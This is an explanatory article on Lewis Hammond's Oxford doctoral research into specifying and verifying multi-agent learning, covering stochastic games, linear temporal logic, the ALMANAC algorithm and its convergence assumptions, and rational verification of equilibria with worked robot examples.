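# Lewis Hammond's doctoral research on specifying and verifying multi-agent learning

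## The research question and the concepts behind it

Lewis Hammond's doctoral research at the University of Oxford concerns groups of artificial agents, which are programs or robots that observe their surroundings and choose actions. Many such agents learn by trial and error instead of following a programmer's rules. Hammond studies whether one can state precisely what a group of learning agents must do over time, and then prove that the group will do it. His work combines machine learning, game theory and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software.

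Proofs about software usually start from a complete description of the software and its environment. Learning agents often work in environments that nobody has fully described, and they develop their behaviour only during training. Groups of agents add a further difficulty, because each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and the others may have different goals.

### The doctoral project

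Hammond took a first degree in mathematics and philosophy at Warwick and a master's in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, according to the University of Oxford's page *Lewis Hammond*. The Foresight Institute, which hosted a talk by Hammond, lists three supervisors for the Oxford DPhil (the university's name for a PhD): Michael Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate and Julian Gutierrez. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, funded the project through a doctoral studentship.

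Hammond's stated aim, in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Lewis Hammond*, was to develop rigorous techniques that help to "identify or induce particular properties" of a multi-agent system in equilibrium. An equilibrium is, roughly, a pattern of behaviour that no agent has a reason to leave. Identifying a property means finding out whether the system will have it, and inducing one means building or training the system so that it does. The profile emphasises uncertain environments, which involve chance and which agents may know or observe only in part.

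Most of the project's published work on specification and verification appears in two papers from 2021. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues) presents ALMANAC, an algorithm that trains a team of agents to meet requirements written in a formal language about time. *Rational verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues) surveys methods for working out what agents will do if each pursues its own preferences. Both papers grew out of the supervisors' earlier research. Abate had worked on training a single agent from logical formulas, and Wooldridge and Gutierrez had co-written a 2016 paper on rational verification.

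Later work on causal games adds cause and effect to game theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the approach, which is also the subject of co-author James Fox's Oxford thesis, *Causality and strategic reasoning* (2024). In a December 2023 talk, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond spoke of "finishing up" the doctorate while serving as research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on making AI systems more cooperative. Hammond still held that post in September 2026, when *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced the foundation's new chief executive.

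### Two robots and a doorway

A small example introduces the concepts. Two robots carry parcels from a storeroom to an office, and the only route is through a doorway wide enough for one. If both are in the doorway at once, they collide. At every step, each robot either waits or tries to move one place along its route, which runs from the storeroom to the doorway to the office and back the same way. One time in ten, a robot that tries to move slips and stays where it is. A robot picks up a parcel whenever it reaches the storeroom and hands it over on reaching the office, which takes one step.

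Each robot is therefore always in one of five situations: in the storeroom with a parcel, in the doorway on the way out, handing over in the office, idle in the office, or in the doorway on the way back. With two robots, the system has 5 × 5 = 25 states, one for each combination of situations.

This is a stochastic game, a model in which several agents act at once, step after step, and chance helps decide the next state. Hammond and colleagues define it as a tuple G = (N, S, A, T, γ, R):

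- N is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- S is the set of states, here 25.
- A contains each agent's possible actions, here "go" and "wait".
- T, the transition function, gives the probability of each next state for every state and every combination of actions. If both robots go from the storeroom, both reach the doorway with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, exactly one does with probability 0.18, and both slip with probability 0.01.
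- R gives each agent a numerical reward at each step.
- γ, the discount rate, is an optional number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A delay of t steps multiplies a reward by γ to the power t.

A strategy is a rule for how an agent acts. The simplest kind, a memoryless strategy, assigns probabilities to the agent's actions based only on the current state. Other strategies also use the history. A joint strategy consists of one strategy for each agent.

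In one joint strategy for the doorway, a robot in the doorway always keeps going while the other waits. When the doorway is empty, robot 1 goes if the two robots are in the same room, and robot 2 goes if they are in different rooms. If both start in the storeroom, robot 1 crosses first and robot 2 follows, then robot 1 returns and robot 2 follows again. This strategy requires no memory, but the robots would need some to take turns leaving the storeroom first, because the state with both robots in the storeroom is the same whichever of them led last time.

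Once the agents' joint strategy is fixed, only chance affects how the game unfolds. The game becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one, so it makes sense to ask how probable a given kind of run is.

### Writing requirements in linear temporal logic

Rewards are an awkward way to express "never collide". With a reward of 1 for each delivery and −5 for each collision, six extra deliveries outweigh a collision if there is no discounting. A designer could raise the penalty, but would have to work out how large to make it in each new environment.

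Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes entire runs instead. It goes back to Amir Pnueli's 1977 paper *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Its starting points are atomic propositions, plain statements that are true or false in each state. For the robots, let d₁ mean "robot 1 is in the doorway" and h₁ mean "robot 1 is handing over a parcel", with d₂ and h₂ for robot 2. Formulas combine these with the usual logical signs (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and with four operators about time:

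- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- F φ ("finally"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("globally"): φ holds now and at every later step.

Hammond and colleagues use a definition in which only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

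The requirement that the robots are never both in the doorway becomes

G ¬(d₁ ∧ d₂)

and the requirement that each robot delivers again and again becomes

G F h₁ ∧ G F h₂.

G F h₁ means that at every step (G), a handover by robot 1 is happening or still to come (F), so there are infinitely many handovers. Reversing the operators gives F G h₁, which would require robot 1 to hand over a parcel at every step from some point on. This is impossible because the model includes the rule G (h₁ → X ¬h₁), which limits each handover to one step. The "until" formula ¬d₂ U h₁ keeps robot 2 out of the doorway until robot 1 hands over a parcel, and also requires that this handover happen.

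A specification is a formula that a system must satisfy. Designers usually need several, because useless behaviour can satisfy a single formula. Two robots that never leave the storeroom satisfy the collision formula, and two robots that crash daily may satisfy the delivery formula. Even together, the two formulas don't require speed, since robots that deliver one parcel a year still deliver "again and again". LTL is designed to leave speed out, which Hammond and colleagues consider in many ways an advantage, though they also want agents to be efficient where the specifications allow it.

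Since chance affects the robots, a specification holds with some probability. The satisfaction probability of φ under a joint strategy π from a state s is the probability that a run starting in s, with every agent following π, satisfies φ. Under the joint strategy above, the collision formula holds on every run, because a robot never enters the doorway while the other is in it or entering it. The delivery formula fails on some runs, such as one where robot 1's wheels slip at every step forever. These runs have total probability 0, so the delivery formula holds with probability 1, which is called almost-sure satisfaction.

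### Model checking, and why samples are not enough

Model checking uses a model of a system to compute whether the system satisfies a formula, according to *Logic and Games for Automated Verification*, a Monash University page for a student project that Gutierrez supervises. Probabilistic model checking does the same for models that involve chance, and its answer can be a probability.

One can do this by hand for the doorway. Starting with both robots in the storeroom, one applies the joint strategy and lists every state that can follow, then every state that can follow those, until no new states appear. The list contains ten of the 25 states. It includes none of the four states with both robots in the doorway, which proves the collision formula for runs of any length. The ten states also form a circuit. The robots move on with probability 0.9 at every step, so with probability 1 they keep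 completing laps forever, and every lap includes a handover by each robot.

The method requires a complete model, and models grow quickly. Ten robots that can each be in five situations have 5¹⁰ joint states, nearly ten million. In 2021, even the best probabilistic model checkers could not handle games as large, or with as many specifications, as the ones Hammond and colleagues designed their algorithm for. Often nobody knows the transition probabilities, so there is no model to check.

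The obvious substitute, running the system many times and watching, can refute the claim that the robots never collide but cannot prove it. Suppose that a faulty sensor causes a collision with a probability of one in a million at each step. A test of 10,000 steps will then show no collision about 99 times in 100. The probability of t steps in a row without a collision is 0.999999 to the power t, which shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so an endless run contains a collision with probability 1. Hammond and colleagues faced this problem in evaluating trained agents, because a condition may hold in every sampled state even though the corresponding "always" formula is false with probability 1. They therefore used a model checker on games small enough for it.

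Testing can support a weaker claim than "never". If the steps are independent, 10,000 steps without a collision support the conclusion, at 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a collision is below about 3 in 10,000 per step. Showing that a collision can never happen requires an argument about how the system works. A finite record cannot even refute the delivery formula, because endless deliveries could follow a long period without a parcel. Nor can it confirm the formula, because deliveries could stop forever after the first thousand.

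### Who chooses the strategies

In all these calculations, the joint strategy was given. A company that owns both robots can install any joint strategy it likes. But if two companies own one robot each, each will choose what suits its own robot, so we have to ask which joint strategies would last.

Consider a single meeting in front of the empty doorway, leaving wheel slips aside. The numbers below are invented payoffs, robot 1's first.

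| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | −5, −5 | 2, 1 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. "Robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits" qualifies because robot 1 would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and robot 2 from 1 to −5 by going. "Robot 2 goes, robot 1 waits" qualifies for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each robot goes with probability ¼. If the other robot plays this way, going yields ¼ × (−5) + ¾ × 2 = ¼ on average, and waiting yields ¼ × 1 = ¼, so neither robot can do better by changing. They both go, and so collide, with probability 1/16. If they kept playing this way in indefinitely repeated encounters, they would eventually collide with probability 1.

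In a game with many steps, the comparison is between whole strategies. Hammond and colleagues call a strategy a best response if, from every starting state, it gives the agent the highest possible expected discounted reward against the others' strategies. If every agent's strategy is memoryless and a best response, the strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium from every starting state.

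Hammond's doctoral work pursues two questions. The first is how a team of agents can learn to satisfy a set of LTL specifications in an unknown environment. The task is to find a joint strategy that maximises a weighted sum of the satisfaction probabilities, without first learning a model of the environment. The weights determine which specifications take priority if they cannot all be satisfied. ALMANAC is the project's answer, and its guarantee comes from a proof about the learning process rather than from model checking the trained agents.

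The second question concerns agents that nobody can train as a team. Rational verification, as Abate and colleagues define it, is the problem of checking whether a temporal logic formula holds in some or in all of a system's equilibria. At the doorway, the robots are certain to avoid a collision in some equilibria (two of the three) but not in all, so an owner who cannot control which equilibrium arises has no guarantee that they will.

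## Training a team of agents on temporal logic specifications

ALMANAC stands for Automaton/Logic Multi-Agent Natural Actor-Critic. Given LTL formulas φ₁, …, φₘ and a weight for each, it looks for a joint strategy that maximises the weighted sum of their satisfaction probabilities:

w₁ Pr(φ₁) + … + wₘ Pr(φₘ).

All agents share this objective, so the method suits the doorway robots only if one company owns both.

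Hammond and colleagues point out that maximising the weighted sum differs from satisfying all the formulas together. Suppose there are two formulas, with any weights that add up to 1. A strategy that satisfies both in 40 per cent of runs and neither in the rest has a weighted sum of 0.4. A strategy that always satisfies exactly one, each half the time, scores higher, at 0.5, even though it never satisfies both. A designer who needs both at once can join them with ∧ into a single formula.

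Earlier methods covered parts of this problem. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate trained one agent on one LTL formula in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2023, first circulated in 2019). León and Belardinelli trained several agents in *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but only on formulas that, if true, become true after finitely many steps. These include F h₁ (robot 1 eventually hands over a parcel) but not G F h₁ (it does so again and again).

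### From formulas to rewards

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, needs a reward at each step. Whether a step helps to satisfy a formula can depend on events long past, so ALMANAC first turns each formula into an automaton, which has finitely many states and moves between them as the game proceeds. A Büchi automaton accepts an endless run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often.

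The automaton for G F h₁ needs only two states. It is in the accepting state whenever robot 1 is handing over a parcel, and in the other state otherwise. The automaton for "never collide" stays in an accepting state until a collision, which moves it permanently to a non-accepting state.

The formula F G p ("from some point on, always p") is harder, because no finite part of a run can show that this point has been reached. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton handles this with an initial part and an accepting part. Within each part, events in the game determine each of the automaton's transitions. The only free choice is when to jump from the initial part to the accepting part, and the automaton cannot return. If p fails after the jump, the automaton can never accept. In ALMANAC, the agents choose when to jump by taking an extra action.

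Such automata can express every LTL formula. Hasanbeig and colleagues use a close variant, partly because the size of the older alternative, the deterministic Rabin automaton, can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Each state of the product game consists of a state of the original game and one state per automaton. With the collision formula and the two delivery formulas, the doorway game has at most 25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 200 product states. A strategy that is memoryless in the product game can still use the past, because the automaton states record the relevant part of it. ALMANAC keeps track of only the current product state and never builds the whole product.

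For each formula, the agents receive a reward of 1 whenever its automaton is in an accepting state. Only then does the discount γ apply; at all other steps the discount is 1, so waiting costs nothing. A run that satisfies the formula earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and a failing run with f rewards earns (1 − γ^f)/(1 − γ). The weighted sum of the expected totals is the patient value, called the score below.

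Ordinary discounting can favour speed over reliability. Suppose a short route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.6, and a long one reaches it in ten steps with probability 0.9. With a single reward at the goal and a discount of 0.9 per step, the short route scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the long one scores 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.31. If the discount applies only when a reward is received, the long route scores higher.

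### Patient and hasty learning

The agents must estimate these scores from experience. After each step, standard temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for a state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Hammond and colleagues show that this can go wrong when the discount is 1.

In their example, an agent can either wait or try for a goal. Trying succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. At γ = 0.9, reaching the goal is worth 10, so trying is worth 1. Waiting is also worth 1, because the agent can still try later. If the first two tries succeed, the estimate for trying rises to 1.45. If the agent then waits five times, the estimate for waiting rises to 1.036. Later failures bring the estimate for trying back down to 1, but the estimate for waiting can never fall, because waiting is not discounted and each update therefore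 moves the estimate towards a value at least as high as its current one. The agent then waits forever and never reaches the goal.

Earlier single-agent papers proposed this kind of discount without mentioning the problem. The 2023 version of the paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues cites general results on discounts that vary by state, but those results hold only if the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks errors. With a discount of 1, it may not be.

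ALMANAC uses a "patient" update instead. It delays updating the states it passes through until a reward arrives or it reaches a state with an estimated value of 0. Any value passed back from a later state is then multiplied by a discount below 1, which makes the update a contraction again.

Even with correct estimates, trying and waiting both have a value of 1. To break such ties, ALMANAC learns a second, "hasty" value with an ordinary discount at every step, and maximises it only among strategies that maximise the patient value. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words by first letter, then by second. Joar Skalse, Hammond and Abate developed the general approach in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which the ALMANAC paper cites as forthcoming.

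ALMANAC is an actor-critic method in which the critics estimate the values and the actors adjust the strategies. The actors follow natural gradients. An ordinary gradient depends on which parameters the designer uses to represent the strategy, and can shrink almost to nothing on plateaus. The natural gradient corrects for this with the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to changes in each parameter.

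The parts of the algorithm learn at different speeds. In the inner loop, the critics change fastest, followed by the patient part of the gradient, the hasty part, and finally a multiplier that penalises any loss of patient value. The strategies change only once the gradients have settled.

### How close to 1 the discount must be

Proposition 1 in the paper links the score to the original problem. It states that for some γ below 1, every joint strategy with the highest score also maximises the weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities. An example with one formula shows why γ matters:

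| Strategy | Satisfaction probability | Rewards on each failing run | Score at γ = 0.9 | Score at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 18.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 10 | 9.30 | 17.6 |

At 0.9 the less reliable strategy B wins, because its failing runs earn many rewards before they fail. At 0.95 the order is right. In the proof, a is the satisfaction probability of the best strategy, b that of an inferior one, and f the largest number of rewards on any failing run. The best strategy scores higher if

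γ > ((1 − a)/(1 − b))^(1/f).

Here the bound is 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933. A designer can't calculate it in advance, since a, b and f all depend on the unknown game.

The proof also has a gap, because f need not be finite. Suppose a robot following some strategy breaks down for good with probability ½ on each lap. Every run eventually fails, but a failing run can contain any number of deliveries. The bound rises towards 1 as f grows (about 0.9993 for f = 1,000), so if f has no upper limit, the proof yields no usable discount.

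A different argument closes the gap for a single formula. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ) times a strategy's score approaches its satisfaction probability, even when f has no maximum. The product game has only finitely many deterministic memoryless joint strategies, so for some γ below 1, any of them with a lower satisfaction probability than the best also has a lower score. One of these strategies always attains the highest possible score, so a learner that finds it also maximises the satisfaction probability.

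With two formulas, randomised strategies cause a further problem. For example, a robot might be required to stay in the storeroom forever (weight 0.6) and to eventually reach the office (weight 0.4). At each step it can stay or leave for good. Its best strategy is to stay forever, which gives a weighted sum of 0.6 and, at γ = 0.95, a score of 12. A robot that leaves with probability 1/1,000 at each step eventually leaves with probability 1, so its weighted sum is only 0.4. Yet its score is about 19.8, because it usually collects a long series of rewards for staying and, since each formula has its own discount, loses nothing by reaching the office late.

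Raising γ doesn't help, because at any γ below 1, a low enough probability of leaving scores higher than staying forever, and lowering that probability further always raises the score. No memoryless strategy has the highest score, so Proposition 1 is only vacuously true here. Allowing only deterministic memoryless strategies would rule out this example but also exclude strategies that some tasks require. For example, a robot that must keep visiting two rooms off the same corridor has to vary which room it enters, and the automata for "room 1 again and again" and "room 2 again and again" need not record which room it visited last.

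### What the convergence theorem assumes

By Theorem 1, ALMANAC converges to within some margin of a local or global optimum if the discount satisfies Proposition 1 and eight further conditions hold. This guarantee applies only in the limit of endless training and gives no number of episodes after which the agents are good enough. The margin is zero if the strategies are flexible enough, for example with a separate entry for every state. Otherwise it grows with the approximation error and the expected wait between rewards, and it is larger for formulas that even the optimal strategy rarely satisfies.

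If each agent stores only its own strategy, the theorem guarantees a local optimum, which no agent can improve on alone. A local optimum can be poor. For example, if two robots must lift a crate together, it is a local optimum for neither to lift. For a global optimum, every agent must store the whole joint strategy, and the agents must share a source of random numbers so that they all draw the same joint action and each carries out its own part. This takes more memory and computation.

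Condition 2 requires the Markov chain over the product states to be irreducible under every joint strategy, meaning that each state can be reached from every other. Taken literally, this makes the learning problem trivial. A finite irreducible chain visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so every strategy satisfies a formula with probability 1 if any product state is accepting for it, and no strategy can satisfy it otherwise. An automaton with an initial part can't meet the condition, because no run returns from the accepting part to the initial part.

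The condition makes more sense if the chain includes the resets between training episodes. After each step, ALMANAC ends the episode with a fixed probability and starts again from an initial state, so training can revisit states that a run has left for good. The proof in the appendix fits this reading because it discusses runs that get stuck in regions without rewards, and an irreducible chain has no such regions. Hammond and colleagues don't say explicitly that the chain includes resets. Satisfaction is still defined over endless runs without resets, so training and the definition of success use different chains.

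A nearly optimal score also does not imply a nearly optimal satisfaction probability. According to the appendix, ALMANAC's strategies always give every action some positive probability, so robots at the doorway will eventually collide with probability 1. If the chance of a collision is one in a million per step, then at γ = 0.95 the score for "never collide" is only about 0.0004 below its maximum of 20, while the satisfaction probability is 0. The convergence proof bounds the gap in score, and Proposition 1 covers only strategies with exactly the highest score. Before relying on such a formula, a designer would have to remove the remaining randomness and check the resulting strategy.

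### Experiments

Hammond and colleagues tested ALMANAC on randomly generated games with 1 to 5 agents, 2 to 1,024 states, and one or two specifications. For each combination, they generated ten games with random formulas and weights and trained the agents for 5,000 episodes. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compare the agents' weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities with the true optimum. With up to 16 gigabytes of memory and twelve hours, PRISM completed 75 of the 100 combinations.

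| Agents | Mean error, one formula | Largest game checked | Mean error, two formulas | Largest game checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 512 states | 0.15 | 512 states |
| 2 | 0.29 | 512 states | 0.16 | 256 states |
| 3 | 0.23 | 256 states | 0.24 | 128 states |
| 4 | 0.24 | 256 states | 0.21 | 32 states |
| 5 | 0.18 | 128 states | 0.24 | 32 states |

The mean error over all 75 combinations is 0.21, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. If the best possible value is 0.9, for example, the trained team typically reaches about 0.7. Errors do not grow steadily with the size of the game, and the largest, 0.54, occurred with two agents and only two states. Leftover randomness in the strategies and the limit of 5,000 episodes may contribute to the errors, but the experiments do not separate their effects. The experiments also lack a baseline, such as untrained agents, to show how much the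 training achieved.

PRISM completed none of the games with 1,024 states. The researchers call their results preliminary, and they had no independent check on the trained agents in games that PRISM could not complete.

### Later methods

Theorem 1 for ALMANAC assumes a suitable discount. Research on single agents has dealt with the unknown discount in other ways. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a 2014 reward design that turned out to have no optimality guarantee, and a 2020 method with two discount factors that has one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) credits a 2024 paper by Le and colleagues with the first asymptotic method for learning LTL objectives. That method solves a sequence of problems with discounts approaching 1, so nobody has to guess the right value at the start, but it doesn't indicate when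 the learned strategy has become optimal.

Most progress with several agents has come from using finite runs instead of infinite ones. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) evaluate formulas over episodes of limited length and give each agent its own formula. If an episode lasts at most H steps, a discount factor γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the distortion of the satisfaction probability below ξ, so a designer can choose γ in advance. For 256 steps and ξ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.9998. Training without a discount is also possible, since the rewards are finite.

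Short episodes also make sampling informative, because each one either satisfies the formula or does not. With 1,000 fresh episodes of a fixed joint strategy, Adalat and colleagues can estimate the probability of satisfying the formula to within about 0.043 at 95 per cent confidence. They need no model, and the number of episodes required doesn't depend on the size of the game. This fills part of the gap left by PRISM, although a guarantee based on 256-step episodes doesn't cover later steps.

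They tested the approach on eight benchmarks, including pursuit games and a coin-collecting game, and reported the best combination of agent and learning algorithm for each. Estimated satisfaction exceeded 0.9 on six benchmarks and was 0.82 and 0.50 on the other two. Their convergence theorem covers only Nash-Q, a table-based algorithm that finished on a small matrix game but ran out of time on the others after 96 hours.

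Other recent work covers a wider range of tasks and settings. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *SpecMAGIC* (2026) address teams that must handle many specifications, and *HyPOLE* (2026) addresses agents that observe only part of the state. In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) combine partial observation with opponents whose behaviour can vary, and train agents to respond to the strategy they face. They report improvements of up to 90 per cent over an earlier opponent-modelling method, again in episodes of fixed length.

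Adalat and colleagues leave endless runs to future work. One obstacle is that a learner would have to identify the sets of states in which a run can stay forever, and when there are several agents, those sets depend on what the other agents do.

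## Checking what self-interested agents will do in equilibrium

ALMANAC trains agents that share an objective, whereas rational verification deals with agents that each pursue their own.

Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification: From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, proposed checking only the runs of a system that arise from Nash equilibria. Ordinary model checking covers every run the agents could produce, including runs that no sensible agent would help to bring about. In their example, eBay auctions have a deadline, so bidders often wait until the last moment, which is called sniping. A model of all possible runs includes both early and late bids, so we can't predict sniping from it without also considering the bidders' preferences.

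A specification that holds on every run holds regardless of the agents' motives, but one that holds only in every equilibrium may fail if an agent acts against its own interest or has a goal the model leaves out.

### Three questions about equilibria

Most early work on rational verification dealt with games without chance. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) extended it to stochastic games. Each agent has its own LTL goal and cares only whether that goal holds with probability 1. If it does, the agent is a winner; otherwise, it is a loser. A joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no loser can become a winner by changing only its own strategy. Because an agent loses at any probability below 1, it has no reason to raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.99.

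The paper studies three main questions about Nash equilibria:

- MEMBERSHIP: is a given joint strategy an equilibrium?
- E-NASH: does a formula φ hold almost surely in some equilibrium?
- A-NASH: does φ hold almost surely in every equilibrium?

In the paper's main example, a sender and a receiver want to transfer a file in n blocks. At every step, each agent either communicates or idles. A block gets through only if both communicate, and even then the network loses it with probability p. Any gap forces them to start again. Both agents have the goal F ψ, where ψ means that all n blocks have arrived.

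Suppose n = 3 and p = 0.1. If both agents always communicate, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and since they can try forever, the file arrives with probability 1. If each communicates only half the time, three blocks in a row get through with probability (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9)³ ≈ 0.011, but the file still eventually arrives with probability 1. Both agents win in each case, so these joint strategies are equilibria.

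If both always idle, both lose, but neither can transfer the file alone, so always idling is also an equilibrium. For the formula F ψ, the answer to E-NASH is yes and the answer to A-NASH is no.

In a second, more reassuring example, several servers exchange messages over channels that sometimes lose them, and each server wants every message it sends to be received eventually. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that a server can keep resending a message until it arrives, so all the goals hold in every equilibrium. Even more simply, a server that sends nothing satisfies its goal automatically. An agent that can secure its goal whatever the others do will achieve it in every equilibrium. But the formula also holds if all the servers stay silent, so checking it reveals little about whether the network is useful.

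A yes answer to A-NASH is also vacuous when the game has no Nash equilibrium, because every formula then holds in all of its equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues leave open whether every game of the kind they study has an equilibrium.

### Letting agents deviate together

The idle outcome is a Nash equilibrium because Nash equilibrium only rules out beneficial deviations by a single agent. If the sender and receiver can make a binding agreement, they will both start communicating. The core accounts for such agreements by including only the joint strategies from which no group of agents has a beneficial deviation. A group has one if all its members are currently losers and they have a joint strategy that makes them all winners, whatever the remaining agents do.

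Idling is not in the core, because the sender and receiver can deviate together and no other agent can stop them. Every joint strategy in the core delivers the file almost surely, so the answer to A-CORE, the counterpart of A-NASH, is yes.

The core is also never empty. When a largest possible group that can guarantee all its members' goals does so, the outcome is in the core. If some of the losers could also guarantee their goals, the two groups together would form a larger group that could guarantee all its members' goals, which is a contradiction.

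The core can exclude bad Nash equilibria, but it can also include outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. Suppose both doorway robots start in the storeroom and wait there forever. Robot 1 wants to deliver repeatedly without a collision, while robot 2 only wants to avoid collisions. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because robot 1 could achieve its goal by setting off while robot 2 waits. But it is in the core, because robot 2 could respond by parking in the doorway, so robot 1 cannot guarantee success alone. Robot 2 cannot join it in a deviating group because robot 2 already achieves its own goal.

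The paper also remarks that joint strategies in the core are always Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This example is an exception, because letting robot 1 deliver would help it without making robot 2 worse off. The core rules out only outcomes that every agent could improve on at once and outcomes that a smaller group of losing agents can escape by its own efforts.

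### The decision procedure

To answer E-NASH, the procedure first translates each goal, and the formula φ, into a deterministic parity automaton. Such an automaton gives each state a number and accepts a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For F G p, the number can be 1 whenever p fails and 2 whenever p holds, so the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is 2 exactly when p fails only finitely often. Unlike the automata in ALMANAC, this one has no jumps for the agents to choose.

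The procedure then works as follows:

1. Combine the automata with the game. The agents keep the same actions, and the equilibria stay the same.
2. Choose a set of agents as the winners and treat the rest as losers. With n agents there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and the procedure tries them all.
3. For each loser, find its "punishing" states, where the other agents can together prevent it from reaching its goal almost surely. This means solving a two-player game between the loser and a coalition of everyone else.
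4. Delete every state that is not punishing for all the losers. Also delete every joint action from which a loser, by switching its own action, might reach a state where the others can no longer punish it.
5. Treat all the agents as a single agent and check whether it can satisfy φ and the winners' goals almost surely in what remains. If it can for some choice of winners, answer yes.

The agents follow the plan found in step 5 and punish any loser that departs from it. For A-NASH, the procedure looks instead for an equilibrium in which φ fails with positive probability, and answers no if it finds one. In the file transfer, it finds such an equilibrium when it treats both agents as losers. Each can punish the other by idling, and step 4 leaves "both idle" as the only joint action just before the last block.

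As published, the procedure can give wrong answers. Suppose a single robot wants to reach the office, but a coin toss at the start sends it either there or into a locked cupboard. The robot's choices don't affect the outcome, so all its strategies are equilibria, and it reaches the office with probability ½. The robot is a loser, but the office is not a punishing state, so step 4 deletes the robot's only moves and the procedure finds no equilibrium. It therefore returns "yes" when used to check whether the robot reaches the office almost surely in every equilibrium. The proof wrongly assumes that a deviating agent with some chance of escaping punishment can reach its goal with probability 1.

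Punishment also requires the agents to notice a deviation. Strategies in the paper depend on past states but not on past actions. For example, suppose robot 1 is meant to keep pressing a button that lights a red or green lamp at random, but it prefers green and can secretly choose it every time. Robot 2 sees only the lamp. Any run of green could be luck, so robot 2 can never be certain that robot 1 has cheated. If the formula forbids any risk of punishing an honest robot, the threat of punishment is useless, but the procedure still relies on it.

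A corrected procedure might be no slower, but the published proof does not show this. The method for MEMBERSHIP avoids both problems because it starts from known strategies and checks directly whether any loser could do better. The method for the core also works without detecting deviations. It looks for a set of winners whose goals can hold together with φ while the other agents lose, then checks that no group of losers can guarantee its own goals. However, it treats each group as a single player, which in effect lets the members share random numbers.

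### What the answers cost

Gutierrez and colleagues state that MEMBERSHIP, E-NASH, A-NASH and their counterparts for the core are all 2EXPTIME-complete. A problem is in 2EXPTIME if an algorithm can solve it in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the input length and p is a polynomial. Even with p(n) = n, this is about 4 billion steps for n = 5, and a number with 309 digits for n = 10. A 2EXPTIME-complete problem is in this class and at least as hard as every other problem in it, so no algorithm can solve all cases in exponential time.

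Long formulas account for most of this running time. The number of states in a parity automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of its formula. If the formulas and the number of agents are fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of states in the game.

For a single agent acting in an environment with chance, checking whether an LTL formula can hold almost surely is already 2EXPTIME-complete, so adding more agents with conflicting goals does not raise the complexity class. In games without chance it does, because ordinary LTL model checking is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, while E-NASH is 2EXPTIME-complete.

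### Agents that care about their odds

In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), each agent maximises the probability of achieving its goal. This is more realistic than treating a 99 per cent chance of success as a failure. Agents use pure strategies, which never randomise, and can see one another's past actions. The problem is still to determine whether φ holds almost surely in some equilibrium.

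This version of E-NASH is undecidable with three agents, even if they take turns. This means no algorithm can give the right answer for every game. An earlier proof of undecidability needed nine agents.

The proof builds a game that simulates a two-counter machine, a simple program that can increase a counter, decrease it or test whether it is zero. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it will halt. In the game, one agent runs the program and represents each counter by the number of times it goes round a loop. Two other agents watch, and at each instruction they can continue or leave. If the first agent updates the counters correctly, continuing gives the watchers success probabilities of exactly ½ and 1/6, the same as leaving. After any error, one watcher would do worse by continuing, so that watcher leaves. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which the program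 never halts exactly when the real program runs forever. The proof works only because the watchers respond to arbitrarily small differences in probability, which agents with almost-sure goals ignore.

The first agent may need unlimited memory to track the counters. If all strategies are memoryless, or if their memory is at most a fixed power of the number of game states, E-NASH becomes PSPACE-complete. Hiding the agents' actions from one another does not help, since the game above does not depend on agents seeing each other's actions.

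| | No chance | Chance, almost-sure goals | Chance, maximised probabilities | The same, with limited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
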